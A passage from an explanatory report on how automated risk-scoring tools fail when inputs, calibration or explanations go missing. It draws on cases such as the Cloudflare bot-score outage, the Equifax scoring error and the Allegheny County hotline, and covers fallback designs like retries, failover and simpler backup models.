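Sometimes the scoring service works but one of its inputs is missing. Many models add up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of fraud, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud. Take a model with a single input:

log-odds = −3 + 1.2*x*

Here *x* is the number of other claims that use the same bank account. For a claim with *x* = 2, the log-odds are −0.6, or a probability of 35%. If the account lookup fails and the feature step records *x* as 0, the log-odds are −3 and the probability is 5%. With a referral limit of 25%, the failed lookup moves the claim from a reviewer's queue to automatic payment.

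Most claimants don't share an account with anyone, so the zero is correct for them. It is wrong only for claimants who do share one, the people the input is meant to identify. A team that tests the tool on typical cases could therefore switch off the lookup and see almost no difference.

The direction of the error depends on the input. If *x* were instead years in the same job, with a negative weight, a missing value recorded as 0 would make a claimant who has held the same job for years look risky. Some developers rescale each input so that 0 stands for the average, and a 0 then makes the claimant look average on that input.

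A better guess does not solve the problem. Suppose 90% of claimants share an account with no other claim, 7% with one and 3% with two. When the lookup fails, the best estimate of the probability of fraud is the weighted average across these groups, about 6%. This estimate is well calibrated, since about 6% of such claimants would be fraudulent, but it is far below the 25% threshold for referral. The tool would therefore pay the 3% it should have referred. A probability alone cannot show that the tool never checked the account, so the result also needs a status flag.

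### When a raw score appears as a probability

Because fraud is rare, developers often train a model on an artificial sample in which half the cases are fraudulent. The raw scores are then calibrated for a fraud rate of 50%. If only 4% of real requests are fraudulent, a raw score of 0.80 corresponds to a fraud probability of about 14%.

A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 in favor of fraud. Because the training sample contained equal numbers of fraudulent and honest requests, these odds come entirely from the features of the request. Requests like this one are four times as common among fraudulent requests as among honest ones. In practice, honest requests outnumber fraudulent ones by 24 to 1, so the true odds of fraud are 4 to 24, or 1 to 6, which is a probability of one in seven.

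This correction assumes that the raw scores were accurate within the training sample and that fraud looks the same in practice as it did there. Its size depends on how common fraud is. In the example from the first section, where the average request had a 10% chance of being fraudulent, the same method turns a raw score of 0.81 into about 0.32, close to the calibrated 0.30.

Without the calibration step, the reviewer sees "80%" for a claimant who is six times as likely to be honest as fraudulent. A referral limit of 0.25 then refers claimants whose true probability of fraud is as low as 1.4%. To keep the limit at a true probability of 25%, the team would have to set it to 0.89 on the raw scale.

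This fault, unlike a high-risk default, leaves the requests in the right order. Reviewers who work down from the highest score will still meet the same frauds at the same points, and monitors that measure only how well the model ranks cases will not detect the fault. Comparing the average score with the known fraud rate would expose it, because calibrated scores should average about 4% and raw scores would average much more.

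### Cloudflare: one fault, two behaviors

An outage at Cloudflare allows a rare comparison between a visible failure and a substituted score that had the same cause. Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, and one of its products uses a machine learning model to give each incoming request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or an automated program sent it. Website owners write rules that block requests with suspicious scores or challenge the sender to prove they are human. These rules act without a reviewer, so nobody can question a strange score before the rule is applied.

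Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the 18 November 2025 outage the same day. The model reads its list of features from a file that a database query regenerates every five minutes. At 11:05 UTC, a change to the database's permissions made the query return duplicate rows. The duplicates increased the number of features in the file from the usual 60 or so to more than the software's limit of 200.

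Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles each request. The new proxy crashed when it read the file, and visitors received error pages. The old proxy produced no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots by score would have seen "large numbers of false positives", while those whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing.

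Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a page of the product's documentation, explains that a score of 0 means the product did not evaluate the request. Real scores run from 1, for a request that is almost certainly automated, to 99, for one that almost certainly comes from a person. A rule that checks only whether the score is below 30 will therefore treat an unevaluated request the same as one that is almost certainly automated.

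The effect of a zero score depends on how the rule is worded. One sample rule in Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* blocks requests with a score below 30, apart from known good bots, so during an outage like this one it would block ordinary visitors. Another issues a challenge when the score is above 1 and below 30, so it would let bots through unchallenged because zero falls outside that range.

Cloudflare's scale also runs the opposite way from the fraud tool's. In the code from the first section, `score = 0` meant no risk and led to automatic payment. On Cloudflare's scale, the same score would seem to mean that the visitor is certainly a bot. A programmer who picks 0 as a default because it seems neutral is still favoring one outcome.

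An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first error pages appeared in customer traffic. Finding the cause took longer, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as the query produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others. Engineers at first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic by 14:30 and the remaining services by 17:06.

The zero scores were far less visible from outside than the errors. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the Cisco-owned network monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes the errors in detail but never mentions the zeros. In the company's tests, a site that challenged a visitor on a normal day returned a "forbidden" code and a challenge page. A visitor whom the old proxy had wrongly scored as zero would presumably have received much the same response, which looks like a bot filter working normally.

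Whether the failure was visible also affected what website owners could do. ThousandEyes saw some organizations reroute their traffic around Cloudflare from about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. This got their sites working again, but without bot scoring or Cloudflare's other services. An owner on the old proxy could have done the same, or switched off the blocking rule, but only after realizing that the scores were wrong.

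The old proxy did not necessarily do more harm. Cloudflare does not report how many requests were wrongly blocked or how many customers used each version. It considered the old proxy's failure milder, and during the incident it moved two of its other services back to that version to reduce the damage. That was reasonable if those services did not use the bot score. But for a shop whose rules blocked every score below 30, a zero could be as bad as an error page and harder to diagnose.

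Cloudflare's email filter lost access to a source of data on the reputation of internet addresses. It kept delivering mail but detected spam less accurately, and Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers.

According to Cloudflare (2026), when the bot model receives a file it can't read, the system will now keep using the previous file. If there isn't one, it will fail open so that traffic continues. The post does not specify what score customers' rules would then receive. If the proxy lets every request through but attaches a score of zero, a customer's rule that rejects zeros would still block those requests.

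A similar incident followed on 3 December 2025. IsDown's *Bot Management Issues* (2025), a third-party copy of Cloudflare's status notice, warns of more blocked traffic because of "an incorrect Bot Score of 1". Cloudflare announced the investigation at 08:13 and a fix at 08:19. A wrong 1 is harder to guard against than a wrong 0, because a customer can write a rule that ignores 0, but 1 is a valid score and a rule cannot distinguish a mistaken 1 from a correct one. The notice gives no cause, so it is unclear whether the software substituted the value or the model calculated it.

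The problem came back in June 2026, when another notice, copied in IsDown's *Bot Management* (2026), reported that some legitimate requests had wrongly received low scores. Here too, website owners could have blocked real visitors based on a score within the normal range.

### Equifax: a fixed date in place of today's

Equifax, one of the large US credit reporting agencies, sells credit scores that lenders use to decide whether to lend and at what price. On 17 March 2022, it changed the code on a server that generates scores. The change made some models calculate date-based inputs from a fixed date instead of the current one, and the error lasted until 8 April. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, describes the incident in its *Consent Order* (2025).

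The order does not state what the fixed date was, but an invented case shows how such an error can lower a score. Suppose a model penalizes late payments from the past 24 months, and a borrower paid late in mid-February 2020. On 1 April 2022, the late payment was more than 25 months old and should no longer have counted. If the server still measured from 1 January 2022, the payment would appear to be less than 23 months old, and the borrower would lose points for it even though every input and the score itself would look plausible.

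Equifax's analysis found that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more. The CFPB concluded that thousands may have received worse credit offers as a result. The order includes no figures for people whose scores were too high, although a wrong date could also produce those.

Lenders' use of cut-offs may explain why there were hundreds of thousands of wrong scores but only thousands of possibly worse offers. If a lender's cut-off is 660, a score 15 points too low changes nothing for a borrower who should have had 740, but it leads to a refusal for one who should have had 670. Some of the wrong scores may also not have been used for a new loan. The order does not break the numbers down, so this explanation is a guess.

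This error harmed the people being scored, unlike the low-risk default in the fraud example. A borrower who received a poor offer could not have known that a server had used the wrong date, and the lender saw a score within the usual range. The CFPB found that consumers could not have avoided the error, and called this an unfair practice because Equifax had put "test code" into a live scoring system.

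Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying these findings. The CFPB's case page, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, lists a $15 million penalty, but that sum also covers other violations, and most of the order concerns how Equifax handled consumers' disputes about their files. In NBC New York's *CFPB fines Equifax $15 million for errors on credit reports*, a spokesperson said the company had settled to put a long investigation behind it and had invested more than $1.5 billion in technology in recent years.

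The order does not suggest that any of Equifax's dependencies had failed. The case is therefore evidence of what a wrong constant does in a scoring system, but not of how often outages put one there. Equifax also sold some of the wrong inputs directly to customers, so scores that other companies calculated from them may have been wrong too. Correcting the code on 8 April fixed Equifax's later scores, but it could not by itself correct those companies' scores or change the terms that lenders had already offered.

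## How reviewers decide when the explanation is missing

When only the explanation module fails, cases still take their usual route, and the reviewer of the invented advance request sees "30%" above an empty box. The reviewer's decision then depends on how people use a score without an explanation. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on whether adding explanations to AI advice helps, so applying it to explanations that break takes some care.

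### What people do with a bare score

In an experiment at Ohio State University, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods compared scores and explanations, separately and together. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive care cases. Their paper, "Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings", appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025).

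Participants always saw the patient's vital signs, lab results and demographic details. In one condition they had no other help. In the other three, an AI tool added a percentage for the risk of an emergency (a score), annotations that highlighted the relevant data (an explanation), or both. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, and they did well if they rated the emergency patients higher than the others.

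In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other cases on their own. Suppose that nurses without AI rate their concern for emergency patients four points higher than for other patients. A 100% loss would erase that gap, and a 120% loss would reverse it, so nurses would be slightly less concerned about the emergency patients than about the others.

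Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference. Annotations without the percentage moved the ratings in the same directions, but less strongly. The percentage appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that it "swept everything else away". This happened even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. The nurses could easily handle some of these cases on their own, but did badly on them when the screen showed a misleading percentage.

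For a tool with a similar design, losing the annotations would hardly matter as long as the percentage stayed. A wrong percentage would be dangerous whether or not the explanation module was working. But most participants were undergraduates, and they rated their concern rather than making treatment decisions. The study was also designed to cover good, mediocre and poor predictions, so it shows how people respond to a very misleading score but not how often they would see one.

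Explanations did little to improve specialists' accuracy in a smaller experiment. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and finally with an added image showing which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the explanation, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

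*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; "XAI" stands for explainable AI) combined 33 studies of classification tasks, in which each answer was either right or wrong. The table expresses the differences in units of standard deviation, which measures how much participants vary.

| Comparison | Average difference in performance | 95% confidence interval |
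|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, leaving out studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If reviewers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations is about one percentage point. Reviewers who get 80% of cases right with explanations would get about 79% right without them. The true difference may be even smaller, since the studies with the weakest methods reported the largest benefits.

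The type of explanation made little difference. The average benefit was 0.11 for feature attribution, which lists the facts that moved the score, as in the invented request; 0.07 for examples of similar cases; and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the prediction. These differences could be due to chance.

An average of this kind combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. If explanations make people follow all advice more readily, they help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong, so the average effect stays small. A team that expects its scores to be unreliable during an outage therefore needs to know how explanations affect people's willingness to follow bad advice.

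### Whether losing the explanation could help

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool despite evidence that it is wrong. A list of reasons could strengthen this tendency by making the score more convincing without making it more accurate. A reviewer who reads "shared bank account" may feel that the tool has already checked the case, while one who sees only "30%" has to open the file and form an opinion. If so, an outage of the explanation module might improve decisions when the score is wrong.

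*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes the original hope that explanations would lead people to reject advice when they saw flaws in its reasoning. By 2023, studies had generally failed to confirm this. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on clinicians, found that wrong advice substantially lowered their performance and that they often could not tell it from correct advice. Explanations sometimes made them more likely to accept the wrong advice.

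In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analyzed 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. For each study, they compared people working with an AI against the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. When participants saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations. Across all conditions without such feedback, with or without explanations, the deficit was 0.17.

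Many reviewers work without reliable feedback. They may never learn whether a claimant was honest after approving a benefit advance, and they rarely get proof either way after declining one. If the figures are taken at face value, such an office might do better if it never restored its explanation module.

One problem with this reading is that Berger and colleagues compare the human-AI combination with its better member, not with the same combination without the explanation. The combination can fall short simply because people sometimes overrule a very good AI. Vaccaro and colleagues had found deficits when the AI outperformed people and gains when people outperformed the AI. If researchers tended to test explanations with stronger models, the deficit would look larger even if the explanations did no harm. Berger and colleagues found that the effects kept the same directions when they added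 the earlier meta-analysis's other explanatory factors to their model one at a time, but they describe their results as correlational. Haag compared explained and unexplained advice directly and found a small benefit from explanations.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is more useful here because it separates the results for right and wrong advice. Some participants received AI advice with a plain-language explanation and others received it without one. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain on correct advice is not evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

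These rates let us estimate when losing the explanation would help. In the table, a sound decision means following correct advice or overriding wrong advice.

| Share of the advice that is correct | Sound decisions without explanations | Sound decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 71% |
| 50% | 55% | 56% |
| 20% | 46% | 45% |

The two lines cross when about a third of the advice is correct. A working model should be right much more often than that, but a broken one may not be. When the drug classification service in Boston returned an empty list, about three-quarters of the reminders doctors saw were beyond the number Wright and colleagues would have expected. With advice that bad, adding a persuasive explanation to every reminder could have made things worse.

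Some errors also do more harm than others. When 90% of advice is correct, explanations prevent about 18 wrongful rejections of good advice for every acceptance of bad advice they cause. Losing the explanation would therefore reduce total harm only if accepting bad advice were more than about 18 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. That ratio is very uncertain, because the experiment measured the effect on bad advice imprecisely. At the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, explanations lower the rate of overriding bad advice by about 8.5 percentage points instead of 2.3, and the ratio falls to about five. It is quite plausible that sending a patient home with an undetected infection is five times as harmful as rejecting good advice.

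Some explanations reduce reliance on wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) asked people to solve mazes with the help of an AI. After practice, participants in the easy and medium conditions solved 30 mazes, and the AI's answer was wrong in six of them. Some participants also received explanations that showed the AI's path through the maze. The explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong answer in hard mazes, but made no difference in easy or medium ones.

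A likely reason is that checking a highlighted path is easier than solving the maze. Some of a decision tool's reasons help in the same way. "Shared bank account" points the reviewer to a fact in the file and a question the claimant can answer. A statement that the claim history lowered the score by 0.03 gives the reviewer little to check. Losing the explanation should therefore hurt most in difficult cases where the missing reasons would have pointed to something the reviewer could verify.

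People without expert knowledge can also benefit from seeing the reasons for a wrong answer. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that when lay readers of radiology reports and the AI had both started with the wrong answer, seeing the AI's explanation led the readers to the right one. The review of clinicians likewise found that explanations often, though not consistently, reduced trust in systems that made many errors.

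Feedback may partly explain these conflicting results. In the studies that Berger and colleagues re-analyzed, when participants received both explanations and feedback on the correct answers, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback can help people learn which explanations to trust. However, only 10 of the 74 studies provided it, and none compared groups with and without it. The typical study was a single session of 30 tasks with no practice, which poorly represents someone who has used the same screen for two years.

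Even feedback may not be enough, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The physicians did not know whether the system had passed any tests, and probably assumed it had. Office reviewers would have even more reason to assume this, because their employer chose the tool.

A few of the positive results also come from studies that could not have detected harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, so anything that made people follow the advice would have improved their accuracy. The study is useful evidence about a tool that is giving correct advice, but it does not apply to one whose scores have gone wrong.

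### Losing an explanation is different from never having one

The comparisons above are mostly between people with explanations and people without them. An outage affects someone who has had explanations for months and then loses them, perhaps halfway through a morning's cases. There are good reasons to expect that person to behave differently from someone who never had them.

One is habit, since a reviewer who always starts with the top reason may have stopped reading the claim form from beginning to end. Without the reasons, this reviewer might read the whole file, which takes longer, or might keep to the usual pace and rely more on the percentage. Someone who never had explanations would not have formed this habit, so the gap of about one percentage point in the example based on Haag's average could understate the damage.

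The effect could also be smaller than the experiments suggest if people remember what earlier explanations taught them. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made predictions and could hand any of them to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of how the AI generally worked judged their own ability more accurately. A fraud reviewer who has seen "shared bank account" at the top of the list many times may start checking for shared accounts without help.

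Reviewers can learn bad habits from explanations as well as good ones. Haag describes a 2023 experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how people weighed information and sometimes led to worse decisions. If that change persists after the explanations stop, reviewers may keep giving too much weight to whatever the module used to emphasize.

Whether the tool shows a notice that the explanation is missing probably matters too. A notice gives the reviewer a reason to open the file. If there isn't one, the reviewer may read an empty box as a finding that nothing in the case stands out. A score of 30% might then seem arbitrary, and the reviewer could dismiss it. Or the reviewer might assume that the score rests on reasons too complicated to list, and defer to it.

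None of the experiments above measures these effects. The neurosurgeons received the explanation last, so they never lost it. In the Ohio State study, each participant reviewed cases "under differing experimental conditions", so some may have had annotations on one case and not on the next, but neither the university nor the researchers' article describes what happened at such a change. Haag excluded studies in which the same person worked under several conditions, because what people learn in one condition carries over to the next. That was right for measuring the average effect of explanations, but a study of outages would need to measure this carryover. The rule on unsuitable designs removed 47 reports, some of which may contain relevant data.

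A brief search found no experiment that withdraws explanations partway through a task, with or without telling the participants, but one may exist.

Such an experiment would not be hard to design. All participants would work on similar cases with the same scores, and some of the scores would be wrong. One group would have explanations throughout, another would never have them, and two more would lose them halfway, one with a notice and one without. Comparing the two groups that lost their explanations would show what effect the notice has. Comparing them with the group that never had explanations would show whether people who had come to depend on explanations do worse without them.

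### The false zeros in Allegheny County

The experiments don't show whether reviewers can recognize a wrong score in real work, where the consequences are serious and the file contains more information than the tool uses. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides some evidence from a fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

Call workers at the hotline decide whether to send a report of possible abuse or neglect for investigation, which the county calls screening it in. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. One model estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The tool converts each estimate into a score and shows the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's placement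 score is 18 or more, the report becomes a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

The tool did not explain its scores or show the facts it had used. It handled one type of missing data openly by showing no score when it had too little information, which happened in 7.5% of reports. But some of its live database queries wrongly returned zeros for counts and yes-or-no facts about the people involved. The tool could not tell these zeros from real ones, so it calculated a score as usual.

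De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen up to December 2017. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice in those cases. That left 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

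| Reports | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |
| Displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Workers sent reports with an underestimated score for investigation about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores (the first two rows), so they were not relying on the score alone. Among reports that should have been mandatory, the rate was roughly constant however low the displayed score was. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, workers were as likely to send the report for investigation as if the tool had marked it mandatory.

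Later investigations support the reviewers' choices. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to the family in more than half of the cases where the tool had underestimated the risk, but in only 15% of the others.

The tool still seems to have influenced workers' decisions, which moved closer to the recalculated scores after its introduction. Workers sent 58% of reports with a true placement score of 18 or more to investigation before the tool and 71% afterwards. The overall share they screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it has staff for.

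The figures do not prove that workers noticed the fault. Two reports might both show a score of 13, but in one, the family has a long history with child welfare services that a failed query has turned into zeros. The worker could read about the earlier reports in the records and send the case for investigation because of that history, without suspecting the score. Across many cases, this alone would produce a pattern like the one in the table.

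De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had shown its inputs, which implies that they didn't detect it. Their study is strong evidence that workers used other information and that this protected some children from a bad score. But it doesn't show that anyone could have reported the broken queries to the people able to fix them.

There is some doubt about the size of the effect because De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores later, from records that could have changed since the call. For example, the county might have identified a different adult as the alleged perpetrator. If an investigation added such information, some reports may have received a higher recalculated score because a worker had screened them in. The researchers expect these changes to have affected scores much less than the false zeros did, but the changes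 could make the workers look somewhat more perceptive than they were.

Workers were also less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They clearly corrected these scores only near the top of the scale, where they were less likely to screen in a report whose correct score was lower. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Maryland judges showed the opposite tendency. The judges often accepted a mistaken sentencing recommendation that was too lenient for a violent offense but discounted one that was too harsh. People may correct errors more readily in one direction, and the direction seems to vary with the job. A team choosing a default value cannot assume that reviewers will catch high and low errors equally well.

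### Why the call workers did better than the nurses

The call workers resisted bad scores that would probably have misled the nursing students. Both groups could see underlying data, so access to data alone can't explain the difference.

Where reviewers get their information may matter more. The call workers had heard the report, which was not an input to the model, and they could look up the family's history in a separate system where the facts were still correct. The nursing students saw the patient's data and the AI's percentage on one screen, with the percentage in a red bar, and had no conversation with a patient or colleague to check the percentage against.

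Experience probably helped as well. Many of the call workers had learned to screen reports before the tool existed, so they knew how to decide without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do the same. If they wouldn't, the protection will fade as experienced staff leave, and the tool's performance figures won't show it. An office could check by occasionally asking newer staff to decide cases without the score.

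The two studies also involved different errors and stakes. The Ohio State figures describe the most misleading predictions, while most of the errors in Allegheny County were small. Children's safety depended on the call workers' decisions, whereas the nursing students were rating patients whose treatment had ended long before. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary these conditions, because deliberately giving call workers false scores would be unethical. They offer their explanations as likely factors that controlled experiments should test.

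They guess that explanations could have either helped or hurt. If the tool had listed the facts behind each score, a worker might have seen "no earlier reports" for a family with a thick file and realized that something was broken. Or the worker might have trusted the list and not opened the file. The false zeros would then have affected both the score and the worker's view of the family, and more children at risk would have gone without an investigation.

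The outcome may depend on whether the worker already knows something that contradicts the list. A call worker who has just heard the caller mention last year's investigation would immediately notice that "no earlier reports" is wrong, but one who knows the family only from the screen has no reason to doubt it. Explanations that repeat the tool's inputs can therefore expose a data fault only to someone with another source of information.

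### Why missing information is easy to overlook

Researchers divide automation bias errors into two types. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, for example by declining a claim because of a falsely high score. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the tool did not flag a problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of airline pilots, who may rely on automated warnings instead of looking for trouble themselves.

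Errors of omission are harder to recognize while they are happening. A reviewer can check a false reason on the screen against the file, but to notice a missing reason, the reviewer would have to remember what usually appears and ask why it is absent. In the hospital example described earlier, no one noticed for years that alerts had stopped firing.

For the same reason, losing part of an explanation may do more harm than losing all of it. Suppose the scoring service works but the explanation module cannot reach the bank account data. The request still scores 0.30, and the list now shows "new address +0.08; claim history −0.03". An empty box would have looked odd, but this list looks complete, so the reviewer phones to ask about the move, gets a satisfactory answer and never mentions the shared account. An average of 0.10 plus these two contributions gives 0.15, not 0.30, but few reviewers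 will do that sum for every case, and many screens don't show the numbers.

Working conditions can make such errors more likely. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize, people rely on decision support too much when tasks are complex and time is short, and less when they have to answer to others for their decisions. Outages can create the first two conditions. If the tool gives every unscored request a high default score, the queue can more than triple, as in the earlier example, leaving reviewers less time for each file when they most need to read it.

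Reviewers may also not know clearly what a complete explanation looks like. Some cases have one strong reason and others have five weak ones, so a short list is not suspicious in itself. A supervisor who sees a whole day's lists could notice that "shared bank account" had disappeared from all of them, but a reviewer who opens 20 files has much less evidence. If the tool marks the missing item with a line such as "bank account check unavailable", the reviewer does not have to notice the absence and can ask the claimant about the account.

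## What can stand in for the broken part

A line such as "bank account check unavailable" tells the reviewer that a check is missing but does not replace it. To replace it, the tool can call the same service again, call a second copy, reuse an earlier result, switch to a simpler model or a fixed rule, or leave the judgement to the reviewer alone. Each substitute takes over only after something has detected the failure, so none of them helps when the service returns a wrong answer in the correct format and nobody notices.

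### Asking again

A retry repeats the failed call, either at once or after a short delay. It works well against brief, random faults such as a lost network message. If 2% of calls time out and attempts are independent, three attempts in a row fail for only eight requests in a million. A retry needs only a time limit for each attempt, a maximum number of attempts, and a request that is safe to repeat, such as scoring a claim rather than paying it.

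The attempts must all fit within the tool's time limit. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service that must answer within 300 milliseconds. With a timeout of 100 milliseconds, the tool can call three times, but if all three time out, it has no time left to try anything else. A longer timeout lets more slow calls finish but allows fewer attempts.

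Short timeouts can also disadvantage people with long files, whose records take longer to fetch. If one claimant's lookup always takes 150 milliseconds, all three attempts will time out, even though a single attempt with the full 300 milliseconds would have succeeded.

Retries do the most damage when a service is failing because it is overloaded. If every caller tries three times, the service may receive up to three times its usual traffic. OpenAI (2026) reported a mild case from 12 February, when a routine software release made some of its server clusters reject ChatGPT requests. Successful requests fell by about 35% at the worst point, and retries temporarily added to the traffic.

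A circuit breaker limits this effect. It is a piece of code that counts failed calls, stops sending new ones when too many fail, and lets one through now and then to test whether the service has recovered. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends it in *Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*. (Engineers usually call a breaker "open" when it blocks calls, as in an electrical circuit. Failing open means the reverse, letting cases through.)

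### A second copy of the service

Failover sends the request to another copy of the same model. The second copy needs the same model version, the same calibration settings and enough spare capacity. If two copies each run at 70% of their capacity, neither can take over for the other, because the remaining copy would have to handle 140% of its capacity.

A second copy helps only to the extent that the two copies fail independently. If each is down 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down together for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each copy's downtime comes from a shared cause, they are down together for more than nine hours a year. Such causes include a faulty software release that reaches both copies at once and a shared data feed. A second copy of Cloudflare's bot model would have read the same oversized file and failed too.

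Copies can also give different results while both appear healthy. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a fault in 2025 that put Thai characters into a few answers to English questions. It affected requests to three of Anthropic's models, but not those that went through other companies' platforms. A team that relies on a second copy should therefore send the same test cases to both from time to time and compare the scores.

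*Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Jacob Gabrielson of AWS, describes a variant called proactive retry. The caller sends every request to several copies of the service and uses the first answer. This creates more load in normal operation, but a failure adds none because the duplicate requests were already running.

### The last good result

How long a saved value stays useful depends on what it is. A fraud score can go out of date within days, as the claimant's new address showed, and a first-time claimant has no earlier score. Calibration settings and thresholds change only when the team changes them, so the tool can keep its own copy for months. AWS suggests building such defaults into the software and warns that teams must test them and keep them current.

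Facts from other databases fall in between. Suppose that each time a request arrives, the tool looks up how many claims share a bank account. The database team could instead send it a full list every night. An outage at noon would then not affect the tool. The only accounts it would miss are those that had become shared since the night before. Gabrielson reports that AWS distributes login credentials to its customers' servers this way. The credentials stay valid for many hours, so a short break in delivery has no effect.

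The stored copy needs a date and a maximum age. Without them, the tool could go on using the same list for months after the nightly delivery stopped. AWS also lists the opposite mistake, emptying the stored data because an update failed. The heart patients' reminder in Boston showed how a rule behaves when its list is empty.

### A simpler model

Trustly, the payments company where Polleti and colleagues work, judges the fraud risk of millions of payments a month using Open Banking, in which customers let a company read data directly from their bank. Trustly connects to more than 99% of US financial institutions, some less reliable than others. When a bank's connection fails, the model may lose a whole group of inputs, so Trustly has several simpler models ready.

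Polleti and colleagues describe three layers of protection:

1. For each important group of inputs, Trustly has trained a version of the model without that group. If the group is missing, the tool uses that version.
2. If the data arrive but the model is slow or unavailable, the tool decides whether to call it again or use a fallback model. The decision depends on the transaction, the chance of another failure and the time left.
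3. If every model service is down, a small model inside the payment application takes over. It uses fewer inputs and little memory.

Training a model without the missing inputs is better than filling them in with averages, because the model learns to draw more information from the remaining inputs. In the invented benefits tool, new addresses and shared bank accounts might often occur together. A model trained without the account data would then give a new address more weight than a model that was trained with that data and receives an average in its place.

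Polleti and colleagues also argue that a team can measure a fallback model's performance in advance, but cannot anticipate how the main model will perform with inputs missing. The second claim seems too strong, because a team could blank out a group of inputs in past cases, run the main model on them and measure how much its performance drops. Polleti and colleagues do not report a comparison between the fallback and the main model with inputs missing, so the size of the fallback's advantage at Trustly is unknown.

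The second layer can save time by calling the fallback models alongside the main one. If the main model has not returned a score when the 300 milliseconds are nearly over, a weaker score is already available. Because this duplicates the whole workload to cover a few slow calls, Polleti and colleagues suggest reserving it for large payments, where a missed fraud costs most.

They measure the loss of quality by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Each threshold gives the model one precision value and one recall value, and plotting these pairs produces the curve. The area is 1 if every fraud ranks above every honest payment. A random ranking gives an area roughly equal to the fraud rate, so about 0.04 if 4% of payments are fraudulent.

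The worst of the models that lacked a group of inputs had a PR-AUC 9.09% below the main model's, while the built-in model's was 58.06% below. Polleti and colleagues do not give the main model's PR-AUC. If it were 0.60 and the losses are relative to it, the worst model with a missing input group would have a PR-AUC of about 0.55 and the built-in model about 0.25. The built-in model would still be much better than chance, but reviewers using its ranking would see many more honest customers for each fraud.

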